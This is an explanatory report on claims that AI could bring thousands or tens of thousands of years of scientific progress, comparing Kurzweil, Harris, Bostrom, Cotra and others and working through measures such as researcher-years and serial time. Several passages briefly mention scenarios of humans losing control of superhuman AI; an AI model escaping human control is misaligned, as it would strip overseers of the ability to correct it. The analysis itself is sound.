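# Claims that AI could be tens of thousands of years ahead of humans in science and technology

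## The claim, its main versions and the terms it uses

Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that advanced AI could bring thousands or tens of thousands of years' worth of scientific and technical progress within a century, and perhaps much sooner. The two best-known statements of this claim both use the figure of 20,000 years. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, wrote in 2001 that he expected that much progress in the 21st century. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and philosopher, said in 2016 that one machine could do 20,000 years' worth of human thinking in a week. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark have both put forward a looser version, without an exact figure, in which AI could soon produce technology that people would have reached only in the far future without it.

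The shared number is a coincidence. Kurzweil was counting years of a civilisation's progress, Harris was counting years of thought, and the looser version describes a stock of inventions, so evidence for one claim may have no bearing on the others.

### Twenty thousand years in a century, and in a week

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, predicted that the 21st century would bring "on the order of twenty thousand years of progress", measured at the rate of his own day, instead of one hundred. He got the number by assuming that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years. The trend he extended starts long before AI, with sharp edges, fire and the wheel, and it covers human civilisation together with its machines. He expected people to merge with their technology, so his claim compares the humanity of 2100 with the humanity of 2000 rather than AI with humans.

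In his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris asked his audience to imagine an AI no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. He said that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so the machine should think about a million times faster than the people who built it. In a week, he said, "it will perform 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work". Davey (2016) reported the line that October in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

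Harris's sentence is about the amount of work done. It would be true of a machine that thought for the equivalent of 20,000 years and discovered very little, say because it needed measurements that nobody had taken. Harris ignored the difference between work and progress a moment later, when he asked how anyone could constrain "a mind making this sort of progress". His unit, a year of one team's work, is also much smaller than Kurzweil's, which is the progress that all living scientists and engineers make in a year.

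Elsewhere in his essay, Kurzweil similarly treated time spent thinking as progress made. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, and wrote that one year would be like a millennium for them. Once they had made themselves a million times faster and more intelligent, he wrote, an hour would bring a century of progress. Kurzweil does not show the multiplication, but the speed factor alone yields both results, since a thousand times one year is a thousand years and a million hours is about 114 years. The scientists' extra intelligence and their number add nothing to either total.

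Kurzweil's argument depends entirely on technology advancing at an accelerating pace, whereas Harris said his needs no exponential trend, only continued progress at any rate. Harris made three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are not near the peak of possible intelligence. Someone could accept all three and still reject the 20,000-year figure, because they imply only that machines will become smarter than people at some unknown date. The figure depends on a further assumption, the millionfold speed.

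Harris also came nearest to a literal statement about being "years ahead". He said that to have superintelligent AI six months before the competition "is to be 500,000 years ahead, at a minimum". But the competition here means rival companies and governments, so he was describing one group of people using AI to get ahead of another. No primary source has been found in which a named speaker says, in those words, that AI will be "tens of thousands of years ahead" of humans, though one may exist.

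### The version about the level reached

In the TED 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Bostrom, 2015; reported in Haas, 2015), Bostrom called machine intelligence the last invention that humanity will need to make, because machines would then be better inventors than people and would work at digital speeds. He described the effect as "a telescoping of the future". His examples were cures for ageing, space colonisation, self-replicating nanobots (microscopic robots that copy themselves) and the uploading of minds into computers. He said that the laws of physics allow all of these and that people might have developed them "in the fullness of time", but that a superintelligence could develop them "possibly quite rapidly". Bostrom calls the level such an AI would reach technological maturity, the state in which a civilisation has developed nearly every capability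 that physics permits.

Bostrom gave no number of years. Tegmark came closer in Massive Science's undated *Physicist Max Tegmark explains why AI will help humanity flourish*, where he said that many things people expected to take "thousands of years" might happen in our lifetime. He also told The Guardian, in a remark that MIT News reprints, that controlled superintelligence could quickly take people from "being limited by our own stupidity to being limited by the laws of physics".

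Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI forecasting and strategy since 2018, gives a more definite figure. She told the podcast 80,000 Hours that there is a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the hunter-gatherer era. She described this as "10,000 years of progress rather than 25 years of progress" and expected it to come from AI that automates all intellectual activity. The passage opens the post that announced the episode on 17 February 2026, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan...*. Cotra counts calendar years since people lived by hunting and gathering, most of which brought little change, whereas Kurzweil counts years at the rate of progress around the year 2000, which makes the entire 20th century equal to only some 25 years of progress.

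Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold a more extreme view. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) identifies them as the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and states their book's thesis that humans would, by default, lose control of any superhuman AI. In Cotra's account, they expect researchers to discover rather suddenly how to build an intelligence beside which people are like cats, mice or ants. That AI would have drastic effects on the physical world almost at once, through inventions such as nanotechnology or probes that travel near the speed of light. This is in substance the level-reached claim, but Cotra's account gives no number of years. She adds that other researchers expect technology to approach the same physical limits through intermediate stages.

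Warnings from AI companies' staff in late 2026 are just as dramatic, and they do not measure AI's lead in years either. Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that superhuman systems will soon be able to "revolutionize any field overnight". In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of losing control to a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Converting a multiple of ability like Wang's into years of progress requires knowing how fast greater ability produces discoveries, which he did not specify.

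MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a more modest claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that AI will probably drive a hundred years' worth of technological development in less than ten. Dividing the years each source claims by the calendar years it allows gives a speed-up of at least 10 for MacAskill and Moorhouse, 200 on average for Kurzweil, about 400 for Cotra and about a million for Harris. None of these sources makes this comparison, and Harris's figure is for the speed of thinking, while the other three are for the speed of progress.

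### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all of them. Rafizadeh's *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* quotes Bostrom's similar definition of superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest. Some people set a higher bar. Tegmark's example in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* was a cluster of AIs that together are smarter than all eight billion people. Harris called his imagined machine superintelligent, but he made it no smarter than a research team, so it is closer to an AGI that runs very fast.

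Neither AGI nor superintelligence has an agreed threshold, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. Hector Zenil of King's College London, who devised a test for superintelligence, said in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that some people count AGI as a form of superintelligence. In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, Noah Smith argues that current systems qualify as superintelligent even though their abilities are "jagged", meaning far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Anyone who adopts his usage has to treat the arrival of superintelligence as a separate event from the arrival of thousands of years of progress.

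The meaning of "AGI" has drifted in a similar way. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel in New York where the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. Seven of the ten panellists expected it by 2030. Eight of the ten also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade, which is hard to reconcile with machines that can do every job. When Cotra pressed some of them, they fell back on a weaker definition, under which AGI more or less exists already. A forecast of AGI in that weaker sense does not support a forecast of 10,000 years of progress.

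Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The term covers AI systems doing the work of an AI laboratory, with each generation building a more capable successor, as well as a single program rewriting its own code. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by this loop. The phrase goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s about intelligent machines designing their own next generation without human help.

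### What each version has to assume

A projection of this kind can draw on six premises.

- Speed: an AI gets through a chain of reasoning in much less time than a person would need.
- Number: very many AIs work at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse lean mostly on this premise. They estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans.
- Quality: the AI has ideas that people would not have had, even with plenty of time and company.
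- Self-improvement: AI research done by AI keeps raising the speed, number or quality of the AIs.
- Conversion into technology: thinking leads to discoveries, and discoveries to working devices, without long waits for experiments, materials or factories.
- Room left to discover: nature permits enough further inventions to fill the number of years claimed.

| Version | What it depends on | What it can do without |
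|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century | A rate of progress that keeps doubling; room left | Any particular speed, number or quality of AI |
| Harris: 20,000 years of work in a week | Speed, in an AI as able as a research team | The other five premises |
| Harris: 500,000 years ahead of competitors | Speed; also conversion and room left, if the lead is to be one in technology | Quality; self-improvement |
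| Bostrom: technology from the far future | Conversion; room left; enough of the first four premises to get there | A fixed date or number of years |
| Cotra: 10,000 years of progress by 2050 | AI that does all intellectual work; conversion within about 25 years; room left | A sudden leap in intelligence |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse: a century in under a decade | Number; conversion | Quality above the human level; room beyond a century's worth |

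Kurzweil's row seems to require little only because he extrapolates progress itself, so the quantity he measures already includes conversion. He did not think unaided humans could keep up with the pace he projected, and he brings in faster and self-improving minds to explain how the acceleration can continue.

Every claim in the table except Kurzweil's first depends on AI about as capable as skilled researchers. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said that matching them will take years, if not decades. If they are right, Cotra's date of 2050 is more doubtful than Harris's claim about a week, because his week can begin whenever the machine exists.

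Even people who expect a great deal from AI disagree about conversion. MacAskill and Moorhouse predict the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in high-energy physics and drug development. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, quotes Wang as saying similarly that the remaining obstacles to AI greatly surpassing people in every field are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and no longer intelligence. Cotra thinks that AIs better than any human expert at remote work could use human labour to build robots, and could be running the factories that make their chips within perhaps a year or two. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that informed people still disagree widely about the economic result, with some expecting AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth and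 others expecting growth to peak at 1,000% a year or more.

The premise that enough remains to be discovered gets less argument than the others, although most of the versions with large numbers need it. Bostrom's four examples of inventions are a reason to think that some discoveries remain. They don't show whether enough remain for another century of progress at the present rate, or for the 20,000 years in Kurzweil's forecast.

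## What being thousands of years ahead can mean

A claim that AI is a certain number of years ahead of humans can refer to at least five quantities: years of progress at a reference rate, researcher-years of work, serial time, the date by which humans without AI would have reached the same level, and the size of the human tasks that AI can match, measured by how long they take and how many people they need. The choice matters a lot because machines that do fifty years of thinking in serial time can be less than three years ahead by date.

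### Five measures

Kurzweil, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, counts years of progress at a reference rate. This means choosing a period, treating the progress made in one of its years as the unit, and estimating how many units AI would add. The period can be short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance three times as fast as it had from 2018 to 2024, making six years of progress in two. They put the chance at 18% in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. That question concerned only progress in AI. For technology as a whole, the size of the unit is a matter of judgement, because nobody has agreed how to combine progress in fields as different as vaccines and bridge-building.

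A researcher-year is the work one researcher does in one year. Statisticians already count research labour this way, in "full-time equivalents". DBnomics' *Total researchers by sectors of performance* (2023) gives the example of someone who spends 40% of their time on research and so counts as 0.4. For AI, the number of researcher-years is how many years one person would need to do the same work. This measures effort rather than results, so a year spent rediscovering a known theorem counts as much as a year that ends in a new drug.

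Serial time is the number of years a human would need to work through a chain of thought in which each step depends on the one before. Ten people working in parallel for a year do ten researcher-years of work but only one year of serial thinking. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, adding workers can speed up a job by at most a factor of 1/*s*, where *s* is the share of the job that must be done in sequence.

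*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this law to a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If 90% of scientific labour is routine and the other 10% is serial, a chain of insights that build on one another, extra AI agents can make science at most ten times faster. A century of progress would then take ten years, the slow end of Amodei's range. Reaching five years would require a serial share of 5%. The paper attributes the limit to the logical structure of discovery, not to any weakness of AI. But the limit is tenfold only if the insights keep arriving at today's pace. AIs that had them 50 times faster would shorten the serial part too, raising the limit to 500 times. Adding more copies of an AI would not shorten the serial part, which is why serial time should be measured separately.

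A lead measured by date is the year in which humans without AI would have reached some level minus the year in which AI reaches it. Bostrom had something like this in mind when he spoke of inventions that people might have made "in the fullness of time". This measure is closest to the ordinary meaning of "ahead", but it requires guessing how history would have gone without AI. The comparison has to exclude AI on the human side because people could otherwise match any AI by building one. If humans would never have reached the level without AI, the lead has no finite value.

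The last measure compares an AI with people who have a fixed amount of time. The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed it in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI has to recognise objects and know what happens when someone pushes a string. A one-hour AGI has to handle exams and most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-month AGI has to found a company or make a novel scientific discovery. Ngo stops at a year, which he thinks covers basically everything. He thinks longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, can almost always be split into parts that don't need the full context. Those parts may still have to be done one after another, so splitting a project may not remove the limit on serial time.

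Ngo then adds the size of the group. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of *n* humans working together for time *t*, and by superintelligence he typically means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. Looser definitions can leave the group size ambiguous. A Future of Life Institute petition, quoted by CBS News, defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which could mean each human separately or all of them together.

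*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), uses a smaller team and a longer period. It defines a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The superintelligence also finishes sooner, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. The group of experts is roughly the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The paper fixes the technology at 2010 because human abilities grow with better tools and textbooks, and because the experts could otherwise build a superintelligence first and let it solve the problem.

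They also considered calling an AI superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it would make virtually no difference to what it can do. That is a higher bar, possibly much higher if people can use AI to amplify their own abilities. They decided against this definition partly because it could lead readers to overlook that people are still needed to produce results that people find useful.

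DeepMind's test amounts to between 100,000 and a million researcher-years of labour, and Ngo's to eight billion person-years. The gap in difficulty is surely smaller than the gap between those numbers, since eight billion people could not all work usefully on one problem. Neither test covers more than ten years. An AI that passed one of them would have matched what a very large group can do in a year or a decade. Concluding that it was thousands of years ahead would take further assumptions about speed and about how much is left to discover.

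### A million AI researchers for one year

Suppose a million AIs, each as good as a skilled researcher, work for one calendar year at 50 times human speed. The conversions below are this report's own. They assume the AIs never have to wait for an experiment and that the world has about 12 million researchers.

| Measure | Result | What else it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Serial time | 50 years | One unbroken chain of thought |
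| Researcher-years | 50 million | An AI's year of work is worth a person's |
| Years of progress at the 2023 rate | About 4.2 | Progress is proportional to research effort |
| Lead by date | About 2.8 years | The same, with the human workforce growing 4.4% a year |
| Task length and team size | Ten years' work by a million experts, in about ten weeks | The AIs coordinate as well as the human team would |

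The lead by date is the smallest because humans keep working too. Starting from the 2023 workforce, humans would need about 3.8 years to do 50 million researcher-years of work. The AIs take one year, so their lead is about 2.8 years.

*How many researchers are there in the world?* (Ayan, Haak and Ginther, 2021) cites a UNESCO count of 7.8 million full-time equivalent researchers in 2013. The number of scientists rose by 13.7% between 2014 and 2018, according to UN News' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science*. Applied to the 2013 count, that rise gives a total of just under nine million. With nine million researchers, the AIs' output equals 5.6 years of the world's research.

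That denominator is now out of date. UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives UNESCO's latest figure, 1,486 full-time researchers per million people in 2023, up from 1,141 in 2015. UN DESA's *Growing or shrinking?* (2024) puts the world's population at nearly 8.2 billion in mid-2024. Multiplying the two gives about 12 million researchers, which reduces the AIs' 5.6 years to 4.2, although their output is unchanged. If the number of researchers has kept growing at 4.4% a year, it is nearer 14 million in 2026, and the same output amounts to about 3.7 years.

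Even 12 million is a rough figure. Ayan and colleagues point out that UNESCO's 2013 figure used firm-reported data from the G20 countries, a tenth of all countries, although more than 160 countries have universities that award doctorates. A fuller count would make the AIs' contribution look smaller. But Our World in Data's *Researchers in R&D per million people* (2025) lists the social sciences, the humanities and the arts among the fields these statistics cover, and leaving historians and literary scholars out of a comparison about technology would make the AIs' contribution look larger. A headcount would be the wrong denominator, because it gives a professor who does research one day a week the same weight as a full-time researcher.

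How much progress a given amount of research effort would produce is less certain than any of these counts. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI could overtake all human researchers in its contribution to progress, and that its research effort, measured in researcher-equivalents, could then grow another millionfold within a decade. They think this is possible even if AI improves at half its present rate. But they predict a century of progress in under ten years, which is far less than a million years of progress. Discoveries may get harder to make as knowledge accumulates, in which case 50 million researcher-years would produce less than 4.2 years of progress.

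The same conversion can be applied to Harris's machine, which does 20,000 years of a research team's work in a week. If the team has ten members, that is 200,000 researcher-years, which the world's 12 million researchers complete in about six days. The machine would therefore roughly double the world's total research labour for as long as it ran. Its distinctive advantage would be in serial time, because no number of human researchers can get through 20,000 years of consecutive thought in a week. How much this matters depends on how many problems need a chain of thought that long, and on whether the machine could stay on the problem for that long.

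Ten thousand years of research at the world's 2023 scale would take 120 billion researcher-years. The million AIs in the example would need 2,400 years to do that. Finishing in one year at the same speed would take 2.4 billion AIs.

### Cases that separate the measures

Growth in human research matters little over four years but enormously over thousands. If the number of researchers kept growing by 4.4% a year, humans would do 10,000 years' worth of research at the 2023 rate in about 141 years. (After *T* years they would have done (1.044^*T* − 1)/0.043 years' worth.) Growth can't realistically continue that long, because it would require more than five billion researchers by the end, about half of the 10.2 billion people UN DESA expects once the world's population has peaked and begun to fall. If the workforce stopped growing at 100 million, the same research would take about 1,200 years.

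An AI could therefore deliver 10,000 years of progress at the reference rate and still be only 1,200 years ahead of when humans would have reached the same point. Both figures are again calculated as if progress were proportional to effort. Dividing a quantity of discoveries by today's rate gives the AI's lead over humanity only if the rate of human discovery stays the same.

DeepMind's fixed date of 2010 avoids that problem but creates a smaller one. An AI could pass the test and still lose to the best large group of people working today, because experts with the tools of 2026 would be stronger than the team in the test.

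A lead can also be confined to one subject. Genewein and colleagues attribute several mathematical results to recent AI, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a single batch of several hundred manuscripts. Progress in medicine is harder to speed up. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) reports estimated speedups of 1.3 to 2 times for drug discovery up to the preclinical stage, and 150 to 300 times for research done entirely on computers.

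The largest of these estimates comes from BioResearcher, an automated system that reportedly took about eight hours to complete research cycles that traditionally last seven to fourteen weeks. Counting every hour of those weeks, including nights and weekends, makes the system 150 to 300 times faster, which is the right ratio for someone waiting for the result. To measure the labour it replaced, only the hours in a 40-hour working week should count, and the ratio falls to between 35 and 70.

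Suppose an AI were a thousand years ahead in mathematics and level with humans in everything else. Measured by date, it would have a separate lead in each subject. Its overall lead would depend on the weight given to mathematics. A weight of 1% would put it ten years ahead, and 10% would put it a hundred years ahead. DeepMind's test avoids this weighting by requiring superiority in virtually all domains, so the AI would fail no matter how good its mathematics became. Whether people agreed with that result could depend on what they wanted from the AI. Someone who wanted a cure for cancer would agree, but a number theorist might not.

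How far ahead someone is also depends on whether unbuilt designs count. In the 1830s Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer but never completed it, and engineers first built working programmable computers about a century later. His design put him about a hundred years ahead, but he wasn't ahead at all if only working machines count. The same ambiguity would apply to an AI that had many correct designs but no factory to build them.

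Researcher-years and serial time don't account for building the technology. Genewein and colleagues also exclude robotics from their forecasts, so a system could meet their definition of superintelligence before anyone had built any of its inventions. They stress that even an AI far beyond the human level would not be certain to cure ageing, reshape matter with nanobots or upload human brains. Claims about being ahead in technology, as opposed to science, seem best dated by when a working device exists.

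### Why "a thousand times smarter" has no agreed unit

Some people describe AI's lead as a multiple of human intelligence, as Wang did when he spoke of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than humans. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that such multiples are hard to interpret because people disagree about what intelligence is, and because even an agreed ranking of every AI system by intelligence would not determine what number to assign each one.

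Ord contrasts the usual way of measuring intelligence, by what a system can do, with the view of the AI researcher François Chollet, who thinks intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. A system that doubles its skills by using a hundred times more data has become more intelligent by the usual standard but less intelligent by Chollet's. Settling that dispute would still leave open how much weight each skill should get.

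Ord uses chess, where everyone agrees on who is better, to illustrate the problem with numbers. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results. A 400-point advantage corresponds to odds of ten to one, counting a draw as half a win, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A player rated 2,800 therefore has odds of a thousand to one against a player rated 1,600. The first player is a thousand times better only in the sense of having those odds. The ratio of the two ratings, 1.75, doesn't measure how much better the player is, because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would lower the ratio to 1.46 without changing any prediction.

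The choice of scale also affects whether progress looks linear or exponential. If a chess program gains 50 Elo points every year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a third each year. After 24 years, it has gained 1,200 points and its odds have grown by a factor of a thousand. Ord notes that papers often describe chess AI as improving only linearly, when they could equally well call its progress exponential. He finds the same ambiguity in overall measures of AI progress, where often nobody has discussed which scale is more natural.

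The Legg–Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use to give their definitions some grounding, is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. It is a theoretical measure, and they say that they do not use it literally. Even if they did, it would not solve the problem with the multiple, because the score has a maximum. An AI could score a thousand times as high as a person only if the person scored less than a thousandth of that maximum.

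"A thousand times smarter" can be defined to mean, for example, that an AI does the work of a thousand people, thinks a thousand times as fast as one person, or wins at odds of a thousand to one. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

### What an infinite time horizon would mean

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, does publish a measure in units of time, called the time horizon. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. It clearly resembles Ngo's *t*, and horizons have been growing exponentially or perhaps faster. A reader might be inclined to extend the curve from hours to years, and then to thousands of years.

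Ord argues that this would be a misreading, because the horizon behaves much like what engineers call the mean time between failures. In a simple model, an AI has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. With a horizon of 16 hours, it completes an eight-hour task about 71% of the time. If the horizon grows a hundredfold, to 1,600 hours, its success rate on the same task rises to 99.7%. Another millionfold increase would raise that rate by less than half a percentage point.

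If the chance of a mistake fell to zero, the horizon would become infinite and the success rate would be 100%. Both numbers would describe the same system, which would not be physically strange. Ord calls an infinity that comes from the choice of measure a "coordinate singularity", a term from physics. Early equations for black holes had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to recognise it as an artefact.

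An AI with an infinite horizon would thus be perfectly reliable at the kind of task METR tests, which is routine professional work on a computer. It might still lack creativity or be bad at learning from experience or from a few examples. Another AI could be far more capable even at computer work, solving much harder problems with much less computing power. Ngo's *t* is more demanding in this respect, because it covers most cognitive tasks and requires an AI to beat experts, though nobody has built a test that broad. METR's longest tasks take humans 16 hours, so any longer horizon is an extrapolation.

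Ord adds that the quantity going to infinity is the length of the tasks an AI can complete, not the speed at which it works. A horizon of 10,000 years would mean that an AI had a 50% chance of completing a computer task that would take a person 10,000 years, and the AI might take just as long.

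## Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress in one century

Kurzweil derives his forecast from his "law of accelerating returns." People use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress keeps speeding up. Kurzweil sees this feedback in every evolutionary process and treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He adds a second feedback in which people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more useful, so the growth rate itself should grow. Any single method eventually runs into limits, as vacuum tubes did, but he expects another method to take over each time.

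None of this yields a number. The 20,000 years come from his separate premise of a ten-year doubling in the rate of progress.

### How a ten-year doubling becomes 20,000 years

The sums below are a reconstruction from that premise, not Kurzweil's own working. Let the rate in 2000 be one year of progress per calendar year. The rate is then 2 after a decade, 4 after two decades and 1,024 after a century. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives

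10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

Counting each decade at its opening rate gives half as much, 10,230 years. The rate rises throughout the decade, so the correct total lies in between:

∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(*t*/10) d*t* = (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

Kurzweil's other figures suggest that he counted at closing rates. He wrote in 2001 that a century of progress would take only 25 calendar years. Closing rates give exactly 100 years of progress in that time, while the continuous count gives 67. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) equates the whole 20th century to about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, which also matches closing rates; the continuous count gives 14. The Long Now Foundation's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a summary of one of his talks, predicts 10,000 years of change in the next 90 years and 20,000 in the next 100. Closing rates give 10,220 for the 90 years.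 If he did count this way, his total is almost 40% too high on his own premise.

That hardly matters compared with the choice of doubling time. The table uses the continuous count.

| The rate of progress doubles every | Years of progress in 25 years | Years of progress in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 89 | 66,800 |
| 10 years | 67 | 14,800 |
| 15 years | 47 | 2,200 |
| 20 years | 40 | 900 |
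| 50 years | 30 | 220 |
| Never | 25 | 100 |

Kurzweil's figures for the 20th century, if read as continuous totals, suggest that the rate of progress doubles more slowly than every ten years. In 2001 he put the century's progress at 25 years' worth at its final rate, which corresponds to a doubling about every 18 years. Continuing at that pace would bring about 1,300 years of progress in the 21st century. His later figure of 20 years corresponds to a doubling every 14 years and a total of about 2,800 years.

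Kurzweil could answer that the doubling time has been shrinking, since he believes that the rate of exponential growth itself grows. But the 20,000-year figure leaves out that growth in the rate, which he considers the most distinctive part of his theory, and the figure is far too low if it is included. If the growth rate rose exponentially, so that the doubling time fell from ten years in 2000 to five in 2100, the century would contain about 168,000 years of progress.

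The book also says that the next 20 years' worth of progress would take 14 calendar years, and the 20 after that only seven. Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that this reasoning soon becomes absurd if the sequence continues. He is right if each step takes half as long as the last, because 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … never exceeds 28, so progress would become infinite in 2028. If the rate of progress instead doubles every ten years, the steps take about 12.6, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their total grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite. Kurzweil expects growth rates to stay finite.

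### The milestones

Kurzweil's broadest evidence for acceleration is a chart of major events in the history of life and technology. One axis shows how long ago each event happened and the other shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie near a straight line, with the time between events getting shorter towards the present.

An obvious objection is that Kurzweil chose the events himself. In reply, he combined fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. Theodore Modis, the physicist and forecaster who had collected those lists, grouped their entries into 28 milestones from the big bang to the internet.

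Modis trusts these data much less than Kurzweil does. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he admits that only twelve of the lists were independent. He had supplied the dates for one list himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and some entries came from a class assignment posted by a biology professor. He also asks whether the acceleration might be an illusion, because people remember more of the recent past and consider it more important.

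His table of dates supports that suspicion. The last eight milestones fall 4,907, 2,437, 1,440, 539, 223, 100, 50 and 5 years before 2000. Throughout the table, the gap from each milestone to the next is between 35% and 90% of the time that remained until 2000, and typically about half. The milestones therefore converge on roughly the date when people wrote the lists. The same pattern would appear if people named about as many events from the last hundred years as from the nine hundred before. Technology surely changed faster in 1900 than in the Stone Age, but a chart with this bias can't show how quickly the pace doubles.

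The blogger Kevin Drum criticised Kurzweil's chart in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005) and extended its line. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" because nobody can extrapolate a straight line when the time axis is logarithmic. He said these charts were meant only to show that acceleration had occurred. That answers Drum well, but it means the charts don't support the ten-year doubling either. For extrapolation, Kurzweil pointed to a different chart in his book, with an ordinary time axis.

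The history in his 2001 essay suggests that, for most of the past, the rate of progress took much longer than ten years to double. He wrote that the 19th century saw more change than the nine centuries before it, and that the first twenty years of the 20th century saw more than the 19th. If "more" means "slightly more" and the periods are compared at their midpoints, the rate doubled about every 160 years before 1850 and about every 26 years between 1850 and 1910.

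This gives him a partial defence against *How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The post points out that 20,000 years of progress in a century implies growth of 7% a year. If that rate had always held, the decade from 1992 to 2002 would have brought as much progress as the previous million years. That comparison fails if doubling times were longer in the past, but a milder objection still applies. On Kurzweil's figures, the 1990s account for between 30% and 50% of all progress in the 20th century. Even 30% looks too high, because the 1990s brought the World Wide Web and cheap mobile phones, while the previous nine decades brought aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power, the transistor and the discovery of DNA's structure.

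Modis also used the milestones to make forecasts. He assumed they were all equally important and defined importance as the change a milestone introduces multiplied by the time until the next one, so shorter gaps automatically mean more change. He then fitted two curves. The first, an exponential, put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with a new one every six days by 2022. The second, in which the pace of change peaks and then declines, put the next one in 2033. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reports that the three milestones forecast by the exponential curve never appeared. Modis thinks the one due around 2033 could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

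The missing milestones are only weak evidence against the exponential curve, because we have no rule for deciding whether a recent development is a milestone. Somebody could nominate the smartphone, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and large language models, and nobody could prove that they don't belong on the same list as the steam engine.

### From cheaper computing to faster progress

The evidence on computing is much better. Kurzweil plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers built during the 20th century. By his figures, this speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The growth continued through four changes of technology, from electromechanical calculators to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

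He explains the curve with a small model. The power of computers is proportional to knowledge of how to build them, and new knowledge arrives in proportion to the computing in use. Together these assumptions give exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The solution he prints has an exponent that grows only with the square of time, which is slower. The curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential.)

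The important assumption is that doubling computing power doubles the rate at which new knowledge is produced. Applied to all of technology, this assumption conflicts with the finding of the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that new ideas are getting harder to find. Kurzweil argues that the law extends beyond computers because DNA sequencing, data storage, communications and miniaturisation have followed similar curves, and because information accounts for a growing share of the value of everything people make. In his talk *The Singularity*, he predicted that this share would be essentially 100% by 2030.

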